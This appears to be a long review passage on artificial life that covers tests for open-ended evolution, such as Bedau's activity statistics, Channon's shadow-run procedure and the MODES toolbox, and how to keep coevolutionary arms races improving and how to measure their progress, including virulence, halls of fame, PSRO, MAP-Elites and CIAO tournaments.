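The comparison is less even than it looks in the table, because the components in Echo were genotypes, while those in the fossil record were whole families. The fossil record also has no shadow run, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that a family successful enough to leave fossils must have been well adapted. They acknowledged that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which makes diversity appear to grow. These problems weaken the claim about fossils, but they do not explain why Echo failed to get past class 2.

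### Channon's procedure and Geb

Channon built Geb, a world of simulated creatures, to see whether natural selection in a machine could keep producing new behaviour. The creatures live on a grid, and a neural network that develops from each creature's genes controls when it moves, turns, fights or mates. Channon (2006) reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass Bedau's test. He then looked for weaknesses in the test, changed the way it corrects for chance, and found that Geb passed the revised version too.

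After many generations, a shadow run contains different genotypes from the real run, so it no longer shows what chance would have done to the real population. Channon therefore resets the shadow to match the real population at regular intervals. He also makes the correction separately for each component, adding a point for each generation it exists in the real run and subtracting one for each generation it exists in the shadow. If W has existed for five generations in the real run and for three of those in the shadow, its adjusted activity is 5 − 3 = 2.

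An adjusted score can be negative if the shadow keeps a component that the real population loses and later regains. Channon takes the most negative score in the run as a guide to how much activity chance can produce. A component counts as adaptive only when its positive score is larger than the magnitude of that negative score.

Channon (2024), in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, combined this method with others into five steps, in this order:

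1. Compute total activity without a shadow, and stop if it is bounded.
2. Build the shadow and compute the adjusted statistics.
3. Check that new activity stays positive and that total and median activity are unbounded.
4. Test whether diversity and complexity keep rising as the system gets more resources.
5. Measure how fast they rise.

The third step uses the median because a single gene that every creature needs can grow older for ever and pull up the mean.

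According to Channon, Geb is the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the third step. Only one other system, a computational ecosystem by Peter-Paul Pichler, had passed the first. A later candidate is Genelife, a version of the Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules) in which each live cell carries its own genome. Channon, Bedau and colleagues report in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) that new activity stayed positive in several versions of Genelife, which meets one of the three conditions.

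Channon designed both Geb and the revised test, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence than his own result. The statistics indicate that useful new genes keep appearing in Geb, but he admits that after the early stages of a run it becomes increasingly impractical to work out what the genes do by watching the creatures. He considers it an important next goal to build a system that passes the test and whose inventions people can see.

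*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) shows how much the shadow matters. It applied the first three steps to ToLSim, a grid world where agents eat one another and clone themselves, in 20 runs of two million time steps each. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and had no clear trend in the other eight. After the shadow was used to correct for chance, every run failed, including the eight that had looked open-ended. Adjusted activity fell below zero, and new activity was almost always zero.

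### The MODES toolbox

A shadow run is hard to build for many systems because the programmer has to find every point where selection acts and replace it with a random choice. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) proposed a simpler filter in *The MODES Toolbox* (MODES stands for "Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems").

The filter keeps only variants whose descendants survive for a set number of generations. If a population has 200 members and the filter is 200 generations long, the computer gives every organism in generation 1,000 its own label, which its offspring inherit. In generation 1,200, it counts only the original organisms whose labels remain. A longer filter removes more variants that survived by chance. In a well-mixed asexual population without selection, the median number of generations before all members descend from one member of the starting generation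 is about twice the population size. Selection shortens this a great deal, so a filter as long as the population size usually worked well for Dolson and colleagues.

A second filter removes useless code. The computer disables each position in the genome in turn and counts it as informative if fitness drops. Two genomes with the same informative positions count as the same component. The filter can miss useful code when two positions back each other up, because disabling either one alone doesn't lower fitness.

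The toolbox then measures four things about the components that remain:

- Change is the number that were absent from the previous set of survivors.
- Novelty is the number that have never been in any earlier set.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative positions in any one of them.
- Ecology is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share of the surviving population. Two equally common components score 1 and four score 2.

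A population that alternates between two forms shows change every time but no novelty after the first cycle.

Dolson and colleagues tested the toolbox on two systems they already understood. The first was a set of artificial fitness landscapes for strings of 20 ones and zeros. Here novelty nearly stopped by the end of the runs under almost every setting. A reward for rare genotypes kept change high, but the populations mostly returned to genotypes they had already found. Complexity rose to 20, the maximum for a string of that length.

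The second system was Avida. Without computing tasks, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as programs became shorter and more efficient. With rewards for logic functions, complexity was still rising when the runs ended. The measures gave the expected results in both systems, which is good evidence that they can be used to compare settings within a system, but weaker evidence that they would detect open-ended evolution, since neither system has it.

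Channon objects that persistence does not show that a variant is useful, since a harmless mutation can also have descendants for hundreds of generations. One of Dolson's results supports this objection. On the artificial landscapes, only populations with a doubled mutation rate still reliably produced novelty at the end, which Dolson and colleagues attribute to random drift keeping new lineages alive long enough to pass the filter. They regard the filter's leniency as mostly an advantage, because drift is part of evolution. That is reasonable for studying change in general, but a claim about adaptation needs a shadow run or an equally strict test.

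Channon's procedure classifies a system as open-ended or not, while Dolson and colleagues think open-endedness is a matter of degree and that attempts to classify systems this way have mostly been unproductive.

### Novel but still learnable

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended for an observer if the things it produces stay novel and learnable to that observer. The definition does not mention genes, fitness or a population, so it could apply to a stream of inventions as well as to a simulated ecosystem.

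Let the system produce an artifact X_T at each time T. The observer has seen everything up to time t and uses it to predict X_T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction and E its expected value. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, if the observer stops learning at any point, something even harder to predict will always come later. The system is learnable if

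for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

This means that seeing more of the history always helps the observer to predict what comes next.

Learnability excludes mere chance, as the shadow run does in Bedau's test. A screen of random static fails both conditions because its state tomorrow is as hard to predict as its state in a year, and watching it for longer does not help. The ever-longer strings of digits that Channon described at the York workshop fail because their lengths stop being novel once an observer works out that each string is one digit longer than the last. An observer who has not yet seen the pattern might classify the same system differently.

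### The choice of components

Researchers using activity statistics must decide in advance what to count, so they could miss something genuinely new. Bedau and colleagues recognised this weakness but argued that large innovations usually leave traces at other levels. For example, a count of cell types would have shown a burst of activity when multicellular life began. Their argument is plausible for major transitions but less so for smaller changes.

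The negative result from ToLSim applies only to the six inherited numerical traits that De Pinho and Sinapayen counted. They treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as one component, and they say that counting individuals or species might have given a different result. They did not count the sensors that predators use to recognise prey, which agents also inherit. An arms race between predators and prey would probably show up in those sensors.

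*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* proposes a single number, Ω, meant to avoid system-specific choices. It applies to systems that move between repeating cycles of states. Ω is the sum of the lengths of the cycles a system visits, with more weight given to those in which it stays longer. A system that settles into one cycle scores zero. Researchers don't have to choose genes or species to use Ω, but they must be able to identify the cycles, and a long cycle isn't necessarily useful to anything.

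### Finite runs and unbounded futures

Bedau defines "unbounded" by what happens as time goes to infinity, but every run is finite. Researchers have usually looked at a graph to see whether the curve is flattening. De Pinho and Sinapayen still did this in 2026 and recommended a more systematic method.

Dolson and colleagues suggest fitting several mathematical curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has an upper limit. Biologists used this approach to argue that fitness in Lenski's *E. coli* has no upper limit. The approach is better than judging by eye because other people can repeat it, but it assumes that the curve will continue as before, and a curve that levels off very late can look much like one that never does.

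Under this definition, a quantity that grows with the square root of time also counts as bounded because it grows more slowly than time, even though it will eventually pass any number.

Maley (1999) points out in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* that nothing physical can satisfy the definition literally because, for example, life on Earth cannot have more species than the planet has molecules. He proposes judging a system only during its growth phase, before it nears the limits of its space and energy. On this view, Tierra's problem is that it reaches its limits almost at once, while life on Earth is still growing.

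The last two steps of Channon's procedure deal with the same difficulty. The researcher makes the world larger and checks whether the curve's ceiling rises too, instead of asking whether the curve would rise forever in a fixed world. This experiment is feasible, though nobody can test every size. The conditions of Hughes and colleagues have no comparable experiment. They refer to every future time, so a finite run can provide evidence for them but cannot establish them.

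### Simple systems that pass

Maley also tried to satisfy Bedau's test with the simplest models he could build. In one, hosts and parasites live on a 256-by-256 grid, and each has a genome of 32 bits. Parasites do better when more of their bits match their host's, and hosts do better when fewer match. Hosts can spread into empty squares, and Maley stopped the model before the grid filled up. Diversity kept growing and new activity stayed positive, as in the fossil record. Maley argued that a simpler model, in which parasites evolve on hosts that never change, also passed. He added that nobody would be satisfied with it as an example of open-ended evolution, because the programmer had supplied the niches and what evolved would never surprise anyone.

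A strict reading of the test would exclude both models. Bedau and colleagues subtract the shadow's activity from the real run's and treat a negative result as zero. In the model with unchanging hosts, new activity was lower than the shadow's throughout the run, and Maley had to assume that it would later exceed the shadow's. In the coevolving model, variants on average did not last as long as those in the shadow, so their mean activity counts as zero.

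But the short lives in the coevolving model also point to a fault in the measure. When a host evolves a good defence, the defence spreads and parasites adapt to it and soon make it useless, so success shortens a variant's life. A measure based on age can therefore miss Red Queen dynamics, which many researchers hope will drive open-ended evolution. Maley suggested counting young variants that multiply faster than any in the shadow, which would detect an adaptation while it spreads.

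Channon's correction seems to make a false "unbounded" result less likely. He reports that Stout and Spector tried in 2005 to get that result from systems that were plainly not lifelike: populations that changed only by drift, populations with a fixed fitness score, and populations whose score changed at regular intervals. None of the systems produced it, and Stout and Spector attributed much of the test's success to the component-by-component correction. Their findings are encouraging, but they tried only a few kinds of system.

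A trivial system that moves purely by chance can also meet the novelty-and-learnability definition. One example is a dot that moves one step left or right at random every second on an endless line, watched by an observer who always predicts that it will stay where it is. The expected squared error in predicting at time t where the dot will be at time T is T − t. This error grows as the observer predicts further ahead (larger T), so the dot counts as novel. It shrinks as the observer sees more of the path (larger t), so the dot also counts as learnable.

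If the observer instead tries to predict the direction of each step, the same dot fails both conditions, so the answer depends on the choice of observer. A defender of the definition could argue, perhaps correctly, that no sensible observer would care about the dot's position, but the formulas include no rule for choosing an observer.

### Novelty and complexity can separate

Novelty, complexity and adaptation do not always rise together. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found only a loose connection between them and recommends measuring each separately.

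In *TerraLingua*, language-model agents leave written artifacts that later agents can read and develop. Agents produced novel artifacts at a higher rate in the Abundance and Artifact Cost conditions than in the Inert condition, but the complexity scores were about the same (0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.60 in Inert). Few of the new artifacts led to anything further. *TerraLingua* concludes that novelty counts as cumulative development only if artifacts also persist, have long lines of descendants and become more complex.

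Other recent studies measure something narrower than open-endedness. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) follows seven competing agents, each a small neural network that controls cells on a grid. One of its measures, ecological persistence, is the share of time that several agents coexist, and it stayed at about 1 throughout training. The threshold for coexistence is low, at a tenth of the maximum possible diversity. With seven agents, a world in which one held 95 per cent of the occupied area and another held the rest would just exceed it. A world in which nothing new ever happened could also score 1. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) proposes a measure of how the local rules of change in a system vary over different timescales. It is more explicit about its limits, stating that the measure captures one aspect of complexity. It also leaves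 untested one of its original claims, that systems optimised for the measure are as rich as those from rival methods, because it lacks a measurable way to compare them.

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham studied Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which parasites and their hosts keep evolving new ways to overcome each other. They argue that general measures can only be a start. According to Channon and colleagues' summary of the argument, researchers should begin with general statistics such as evolutionary activity, then design measures for the particular innovations they find. This lets them measure innovations they could not have predicted.

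It also gives researchers more freedom to choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) evolved patterns in Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life. They compared a rule that rewarded stability with one that also rewarded being different, and left both activity statistics and MODES to future work. With the second rule, diversity was 0.91 per cent higher and complexity 1.06 per cent lower, differences that were statistically significant but very small. They took the higher diversity as a sign of better exploration and the lower complexity as a sign that the patterns had avoided "trivial complexification". But they had not said beforehand which way complexity should move, so they could also have counted a rise in their favour.

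## When does competition produce improvement rather than mere change?

A fixed score stops guiding evolution once a population reaches the highest score it can find. Competition might keep evolution going, because evolving rivals keep changing what it takes to win. In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2015) lists a continuing drive of this kind as one of five requirements for open-ended evolution. He adds that some drives push a system towards greater complexity, while others only keep it changing. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) reports both kinds of change in one system, Avida, where predators and prey produced escalating arms races as well as chases that did not escalate.

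### Rivals as graded tasks

Suppose a designer wants to evolve a robot that can catch a fast, evasive target. No robot in the random first generation catches it, so they all score zero and selection can't favor any of them over the others. *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) calls this the bootstrap problem. The designer could start with an easy target and make it harder in stages, but would then have to choose the stages and decide when to move to the next one.

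Competition can make a task harder in stages by itself. If a robot's targets evolve too, the first ones are clumsy, and even a poor robot catches some of them. As those robots multiply, selection favours targets that are slightly harder to catch, and those targets in turn favour better robots. Nolfi and Floreano give two further reasons to expect progress. A varied set of opponents gives a partly skilled robot more chances to score, and a population is less likely to stay stuck on a local peak when its opponents keep changing.

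### Hillis's sorting networks

Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, applied competition to a practical problem, the design of short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of exchanges, each of which compares two items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For 16 items, human designers had cut the shortest known network from 65 exchanges in 1962 to 63, then 62, then 60 in 1969.

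Hillis first evolved sorting networks without competition. He used populations of 65,536 networks, each with between 60 and 120 exchanges, and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. He started every network with the 32 exchanges that open most of the best human designs. The computer scored each network by how many test sequences it sorted correctly, and only the better half of the population reproduced. The best network had 65 exchanges. Populations tended to settle on a reasonable network that could improve only by first getting worse. The scores also hardly separated one network from another after a few generations, because almost every surviving network passed most of the tests.

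Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test sequences, and it scored a point for every sequence that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, the tests that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. The best network from these runs had 61 exchanges, one more than the best human design. Populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations when the tests were fixed, but Hillis did not see this happen with parasites, even after tens of thousands of generations.

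This evidence is encouraging but limited. Hillis called the results preliminary, and he reports the best network from each method without saying how many runs he did. The task also suits competition unusually well, because a network that sorts every possible sequence defeats every possible parasite. Many contests have no unbeatable solution, and even where one exists, selection may not lead towards it.

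### Three number games

In a complicated task, an observer may not know what real progress would look like, which makes it hard to see why competition fails. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, therefore invented three games with numbers. In each game they could compare a player's results against current opponents (its perceived performance) with an external measure that selection never used. Noble's university lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes how the games work.

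In the simplest game, each player is a number from 0 to 100 and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 players compete. Both populations climbed to the maximum when each player met 15 opponents. When each met only one, the populations periodically stopped giving each other anything to adapt to.

Each player has ten numbers, and a contest is decided only by the number on which the two players differ most, with the higher value winning. In a three-number example, a specialist with (10, 3, 3) beats an all-rounder with (6, 6, 6) because the largest gap is its 4-point lead on the first number, even though its total is 16 and the all-rounder's is 18. In the ten-number runs, players specialised in a few numbers at a time and no true generalists evolved.

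The third game compares players on the number where they are most alike, which can produce intransitivity. Here is an example with two numbers each:

| Contest | Numbers compared | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A (2, 9) against B (6, 8) | 9 and 8 | A |
| B (6, 8) against C (3, 6) | 8 and 6 | B |
| C (3, 6) against A (2, 9) | 3 and 2 | C |

In a population of Bs, an A wins and spreads, and then a C wins and spreads among the As. Each newcomer beats the players it replaces, yet the total falls from 14 to 11 to 9. A B can then beat the Cs, and the cycle starts again. According to Noble, competition in this game can lower real quality, and random drift does not explain the fall. A player with the maximum on every number would beat all three, but selection keeps favoring changes in other directions.

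### When one side always wins

The loss of contact in the simplest game is called disengagement. If every member of one population beats every member of the other, all members within each population have the same score. Selection then has no differences to act on, so any further change comes from mutation alone.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, made loss of contact between two competing populations more likely by giving one side an advantage. Each population had 25 strings of 100 bits, and the string with more ones won each contest. When a bit mutated in the favoured population, the "parasites", it became a one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the "hosts". In a typical run, the populations lost contact between generations 150 and 175 and again between 250 and 500. Each time, the parasites drifted back towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50,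 so both lost earlier progress. They regained contact only when an unlikely large mutation closed the gap.

Such advantages are common. At first, it is easier to find a list that is hard to sort than a good sorting network, and easier to escape an opponent than to catch one.

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy is to reward parasites most when they lose some of their contests. Let x be a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation, and let λ be a setting called virulence, between 0.5 and 1. The parasite's fitness is

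f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ².

A parasite's fitness peaks at 1 when its number of wins, as a fraction of the most successful parasite's, equals the virulence setting. At a virulence of 1, parasites do best by winning as often as they can. At 0.75, the most successful parasite has a fitness of only 0.89, while one that wins three quarters as often has a fitness of 1. At 0.5, the most successful parasite has a fitness of 0. Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random numbers but lowered virulence to 0.75 at generation 250, and the long second disengagement did not happen.

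Lowering virulence keeps the populations engaged, but it weakens selection pressure, so they tend to stagnate below the best solution. The designer also has to choose the virulence parameter λ. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) presents a method that adjusts λ automatically during the run. In tests on sorting networks and mazes, it outperformed a fixed reduction in virulence.

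### Stable mediocrity

Two populations can also stop improving while they remain in contact. Cartlidge and Bullock studied this with a matching game in which hosts try to match the parasites' bits and parasites try to avoid a match. Under ordinary selection, the populations cycled. Hosts acquired more ones to match the parasites, the parasites switched to more zeros, and the hosts followed.

A standard way to discourage such cycles is resource sharing, in which all the players that beat a given opponent split one point. If ten hosts beat the same parasite, each gets a tenth of a point, but the only host to beat another parasite gets the whole point. This rewards rare skills, so the population keeps a variety of strategies.

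This variety can stall improvement. Each population may split into groups of specialists that together do well enough against the other side to persist. A generalist would do better than any of them but is hard to evolve. Cartlidge and Bullock call this a mediocre stable state. They found that resource sharing was prone to it, whereas reduced virulence resisted it in the cases they tried. Diversity helps only if it leaves some players under pressure to change.

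### Robots that forgot

Nolfi and Floreano looked for arms races between simulated robots modelled on the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. Predators had a camera, while prey could sense only nearby objects but moved twice as fast. Small neural networks controlled both. In each of 100 generations, 100 predators and 100 prey competed with the best opponents of the previous ten generations. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey before time ran out, and otherwise the prey scored 1. The best 20 in each population had five offspring each.

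To check for lasting progress, Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents from the whole run. Averaged over ten runs, neither population improved. Individual runs had periods of progress, but sudden drops followed them. The robots kept going through the same four steps:

1. Prey stay still near a wall, so predators that chase them do well.
2. Prey start moving fast, and the slower predators can't catch them by chasing.
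3. Predators wait and attack when a fast prey comes close.
4. Prey stay still again, which works because waiting predators never approach them.

In the best run, fast-moving prey took over at generation 21 and disappeared 15 generations later. They took over again at generations 58 and 98.

The populations lost old defences because selection rewarded success only against recent opponents. A defence brings no benefit when no current opponent uses the tactic it defends against, so a population can lose it without immediately doing worse. If the tactic returns, the defence has to evolve again. Switching suddenly to an old strategy was also often easier than improving the current one.

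Both populations improved over many generations once the prey robots had a camera that covered 240 degrees, which let them see predators coming and refine their escapes. Testing the robots in five different arenas helped less, producing only a slight average improvement during the first 20 generations.

Nolfi and Floreano then tested whether competition had achieved anything ordinary selection could not. They bred new robots from scratch against a single champion that no longer evolved. In three set-ups, this easily produced robots that beat the champion. In a fourth, with obstacles and light sensors, eight of ten attempts to breed predators failed because the first generation almost never caught the prey, a difficulty known as the bootstrap problem. The failed predators caught the prey less than 15 per cent of the time, whereas predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught the best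 prey at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of ten runs. Even in this set-up, ordinary selection could breed prey that escaped the best predators. Competition can therefore solve the bootstrap problem, but its advantage here was narrow.

They concluded that arms races last when a strategy exists that works against all earlier opponents and the population can reach it by modifying its existing strategies. They argued that if no such strategy exists, a population can do no better than switch strategies to suit its current opponent, so cycling is not a failure of the evolutionary process. That is reasonable for the robots, but a designer who wants lasting improvement would need a different contest.

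### Splitting a contest into two parts

A payoff matrix, a table of how each player does against every other, can show how much room a contest leaves for lasting improvement. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) separates contests into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each player has a strength, and the stronger player wins. In the cyclic part, every player breaks even on average, as in rock-paper-scissors.

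Let Pᵢⱼ be the number of games that player i wins against player j, minus the number it loses, per 100 games. With n players, the rating of i is its average result,

rᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ,

and each result splits into a difference in ratings and a remainder,

Pᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + Cᵢⱼ.

The remainders Cᵢⱼ are the cyclic part, and for each player they add up to zero. Here is an example with three players:

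| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +50 | −20 | +10 |
| B | −50 | 0 | +50 | 0 |
| C | +20 | −50 | 0 | −10 |

From the ratings alone, A should beat B by 10, B should beat C by 10, and A should beat C by 20. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves A ahead of B by 40, B ahead of C by 40 and C ahead of A by 40, a pure rock-paper-scissors cycle. The squares of the three actual results add up to 5,400. The transitive part accounts for 600 of this and the cyclic part for 4,800, or 89 per cent.

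If everyone in a population plays A, then C can invade, followed by B and then A again. Each newcomer clearly beats the player it replaces, but no player ever has a rating above 10. If the ratings were instead 30, 0 and −30, with the same cyclic part, A would beat C by 20 and there would be no cycle. A cyclic part makes a population cycle only where it outweighs the differences in strength.

The ratings depend on who is in the table, so they are not a fixed standard. If a second copy of C joins, B's rating rises to 12.5 and A's falls to 2.5, so B becomes the top player although no player has changed.

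### Most cycles at middling skill

*A-PSRO* (2023), a paper on training methods for games, notes that real games usually contain both parts and that simple learning methods often stagnate in the cyclic one. It draws on work by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues, who found in 2020 that many games resemble a spinning top. The top's height represents strength, and its width at each height represents how much players of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends, so there is more cycling among players of middling strength than among the weakest or strongest.

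There are few ways to play a game almost perfectly, and few ways to play it as badly as possible, because losing to everyone also takes skill. Between these extremes there are many tactics, each good against some opponents and bad against others. A population may therefore improve quickly at first and then cycle among these middling tactics. To get past them, it needs enough variety to beat all of them at once, so that only a stronger player can do better.

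The finding is a tendency, and researchers can examine only a sample of the strategies in a large game. Cycles can involve very strong players. In Go, researchers have built agents that beat superhuman programs but lose to human amateurs, who in turn lose to those programs.

### Keeping old opponents

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep testing against old opponents. Rosin and Belew proposed saving the best individual of every generation in a "hall of fame". Nolfi and Floreano tested this by drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations, instead of using the last ten. Both populations now improved steadily and ended close to the maximum score. They used the same kinds of strategy as before, but refined them instead of switching between them.

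The drawback of a hall of fame is that recent opponents matter less and less. By generation 100, the last ten generations supply on average only one opponent in ten, so there is little pressure to counter a new tactic. When both predators and prey had cameras, robots evolved with a hall of fame made steadier progress, but they tended to lose direct contests against robots evolved without a hall of fame. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a hall of fame is most useful where a population would otherwise cycle, and may do harm where an arms race is already under way.

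Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, use a language model to write programs for Core War. In each round, they evolve a new program to defeat all earlier champions in a single battle. They point out that each added champion changes the task less than the one before. Among 50 past champions, for example, the newest is only a fiftieth of the opposition. The computer also has to simulate one more program in each round.

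An archive can also keep results against different opponents separate instead of adding them up. Noble describes Pareto selection, which discards a strategy only if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This prevents the loss of useful strategies, and Noble and Watson found that it outperformed ordinary coevolution in poker. But it can't choose between members of a cycle. In the example with A, B and C, it would keep all three, because each does best against a different opponent.

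### Training against mixtures

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a more careful way to choose opponents. The method keeps a population of strategies, calculates a suitable mixture of them, and trains a new strategy to beat that mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that in an intransitive game there may be no single agent that beats all the others, so a natural target is the population's Nash equilibrium, a mixture that no strategy in the population can beat on average.

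With the three players above, PSRO might start with B. The best reply to B is A. Since A beats B, the equilibrium of these two is A alone, and the best reply to A is C. Once all three are present, the equilibrium is a mixture of A and C, each played five twelfths of the time, and B, played one sixth of the time. Each of the three breaks even against this mixture, so going round the cycle again no longer looks like progress. To count as an improvement, a fourth strategy has to win more than it loses against the whole mixture.

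This method takes a lot of computation because every new strategy needs its own training run and the method needs results for every pair of strategies, which means 4,950 pairs for a population of 100. The population also stops growing if it contains an equilibrium of the whole game, as with rock, paper and scissors, because no strategy can beat the equilibrium mixture. To address this, Balduzzi and colleagues developed a version that encourages agents to build on their own strengths and so occupy different niches. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) also makes diversity part of the training. According to the paper, a method without diverse strategies can get trapped in a local cycle that an outside opponent easily exploits.

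### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search tries to find many different good solutions instead of one best solution. MAP-Elites, a widely used version, does this with a grid. Kumar and colleagues use it within each round of their Core War experiment. One axis of their grid is the number of processes a program starts, and the other is how much memory it covers. Each cell holds at most one program, the best found so far with that behaviour. After filling some cells with starting programs, the algorithm repeats four steps:

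1. Pick a program at random from the grid.
2. Make a changed copy of it.
3. Run the copy to measure its score and find the cell that matches its behaviour.
4. Put the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the program already there. Otherwise, discard the copy.

Suppose a program that starts few processes scores 0.6, and its changed copy starts many processes but scores only 0.3. A method that kept only the highest scorer would discard the copy. MAP-Elites keeps it if no other program in its new cell has scored as high. Further changes to the copy may then produce a program that scores 0.8 and that direct improvements to the original would never have reached.

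The method uses much of its computation on weak programs because it picks parents from the whole grid. A person also has to choose the grid's axes, and two programs that differ only in other ways compete for the same cell, so one is lost. More axes would separate them, but the grid grows quickly. With ten divisions per axis, two axes give 100 cells and six give a million.

Competition adds a further difficulty, because a score is valid only for the opponents it was measured against. If the opponents changed during the search, a program could keep its cell because it had beaten rivals that no longer exist. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by keeping the set of past champions fixed throughout each round and adding the new champion only when the round is over.

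## How can progress among competitors be measured?

If predators catch 40 per cent of prey in both the first and the thousandth generation of a run, both populations may have improved greatly, stayed the same or got worse. The catch rate is consistent with all three outcomes because it compares each population only with its current rivals.

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, whom Miconi (2007) quotes in *The Road to Everywhere*, described the same problem in nature. They saw no general reason to expect modern predators to catch modern prey more often than Eocene predators caught Eocene prey some 50 million years ago. But if an arms race had taken place in between, modern predators might massacre Eocene prey. Animals from such distant periods can't be brought together to test this, but a computer can save members of every generation of an artificial population and let them compete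 later.

### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, argues that researchers had confused three kinds of progress. All of them compare new individuals with their ancestors, but against different opponents:

- Local progress means that new individuals do better than their ancestors against current opponents.
- Historical progress means that they do better against all the opponents the run has produced so far.
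- Global progress means that they do better against every possible opponent.

Selection directly produces only local progress, meaning improvement against current opponents. Suppose prey have used three tactics during a run, and all current prey use the third. The existing predators beat the first two tactics but lose to the third, while a mutant beats only the third. The mutant spreads because it beats all current prey. Across all three tactics, however, it beats only one, while the predators it replaces beat two.

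Historical progress does not guarantee global progress either. Suppose 100 tactics are possible and the run has produced 10 of them. One predator beats all 10 but only 20 of the other 90. Another beats 8 of the 10 and 60 of the other 90. The first does better against the tactics produced so far, but it beats only 30 of the 100 possible tactics, while the second beats 68.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) found that progress against past opponents can continue after progress against future opponents has stopped. In its experiments, predators and prey evolved for 150,000 generations. With the standard algorithm, predators kept improving against past opponents until generation 130,000, but their improvement against the prey from generation 150,000 stopped at generation 80,000. The simplest algorithm in the study produced neither kind of progress.

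Whether historical progress leads to better individuals also depends on what "better" means. Miconi describes a proof by Sevan Ficici that, if the goal is the highest average score, perfect historical progress can lead a population away from the best individual, even if the algorithm stores every result. If the goal is a Nash equilibrium, the algorithm never has to bring back a displaced champion, provided it keeps all earlier opponents for comparison.

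### Tournaments across generations

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a plot of "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO. The researcher saves the champion of every generation in both populations. After the run, each champion plays the opposing champions of all earlier generations, and the results fill a triangular grid. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament adds matches against later generations, which makes the grid square. Bader-Natal and Pollack (2005), in *Metrics and Visualizations Sensitive to Coevolutionary Failures*, group these methods as ways of analysing a table of match results between generations.

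Here is a small example based on the cycle in Nolfi and Floreano's robots, where chasing beats prey that stay still and waiting beats prey that move fast:

| | Prey 1 (still) | Prey 2 (fast) | Prey 3 (fast) | Prey 4 (still) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 1 (chases) | win | loss | loss | win |
| Predator 2 (chases) | win | loss | loss | win |
| Predator 3 (waits) | loss | win | win | loss |
| Predator 4 (waits) | loss | win | win | loss |

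The diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the results during the run itself: win, loss, win, loss. In a steady arms race, predators would win every match below the diagonal, where they face prey from earlier generations. Here predators 3 and 4 lose to prey 1, which predator 1 beat, so the population has lost an ability.

Real grids are often much harder to read. Regular cycles produce diagonal bands, which John Cartlidge made clearer with image processing. But Miconi notes that random drift sometimes looked similar. The method also requires a lot of computation. A full grid for a run of 500 generations takes 250,000 matches, while sampling every tenth generation takes only 2,500.

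Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, used such a sample to study simulated creatures made of blocks. Two creatures competed for a cube, and each was scored by how much closer to the cube it finished than its opponent. Around generation 110, one population had a champion that could beat every sampled champion of the other population, including all the later ones. It was still replaced by a new creature that did slightly better against the current opponent. The other population then evolved a counter to the new creature and took the lead. The win rate during the run would have shown the change of leader, but not that the losing population had already evolved a creature that could beat those later champions.

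### Opponents from outside the run

A tournament within one run can establish historical progress, but it is weak evidence of global progress. Miconi compares using it to measure global progress to testing a learning system on its own training data. Opponents from later generations provide a slightly better test, but they descend from opponents that the individual or its ancestors already faced.

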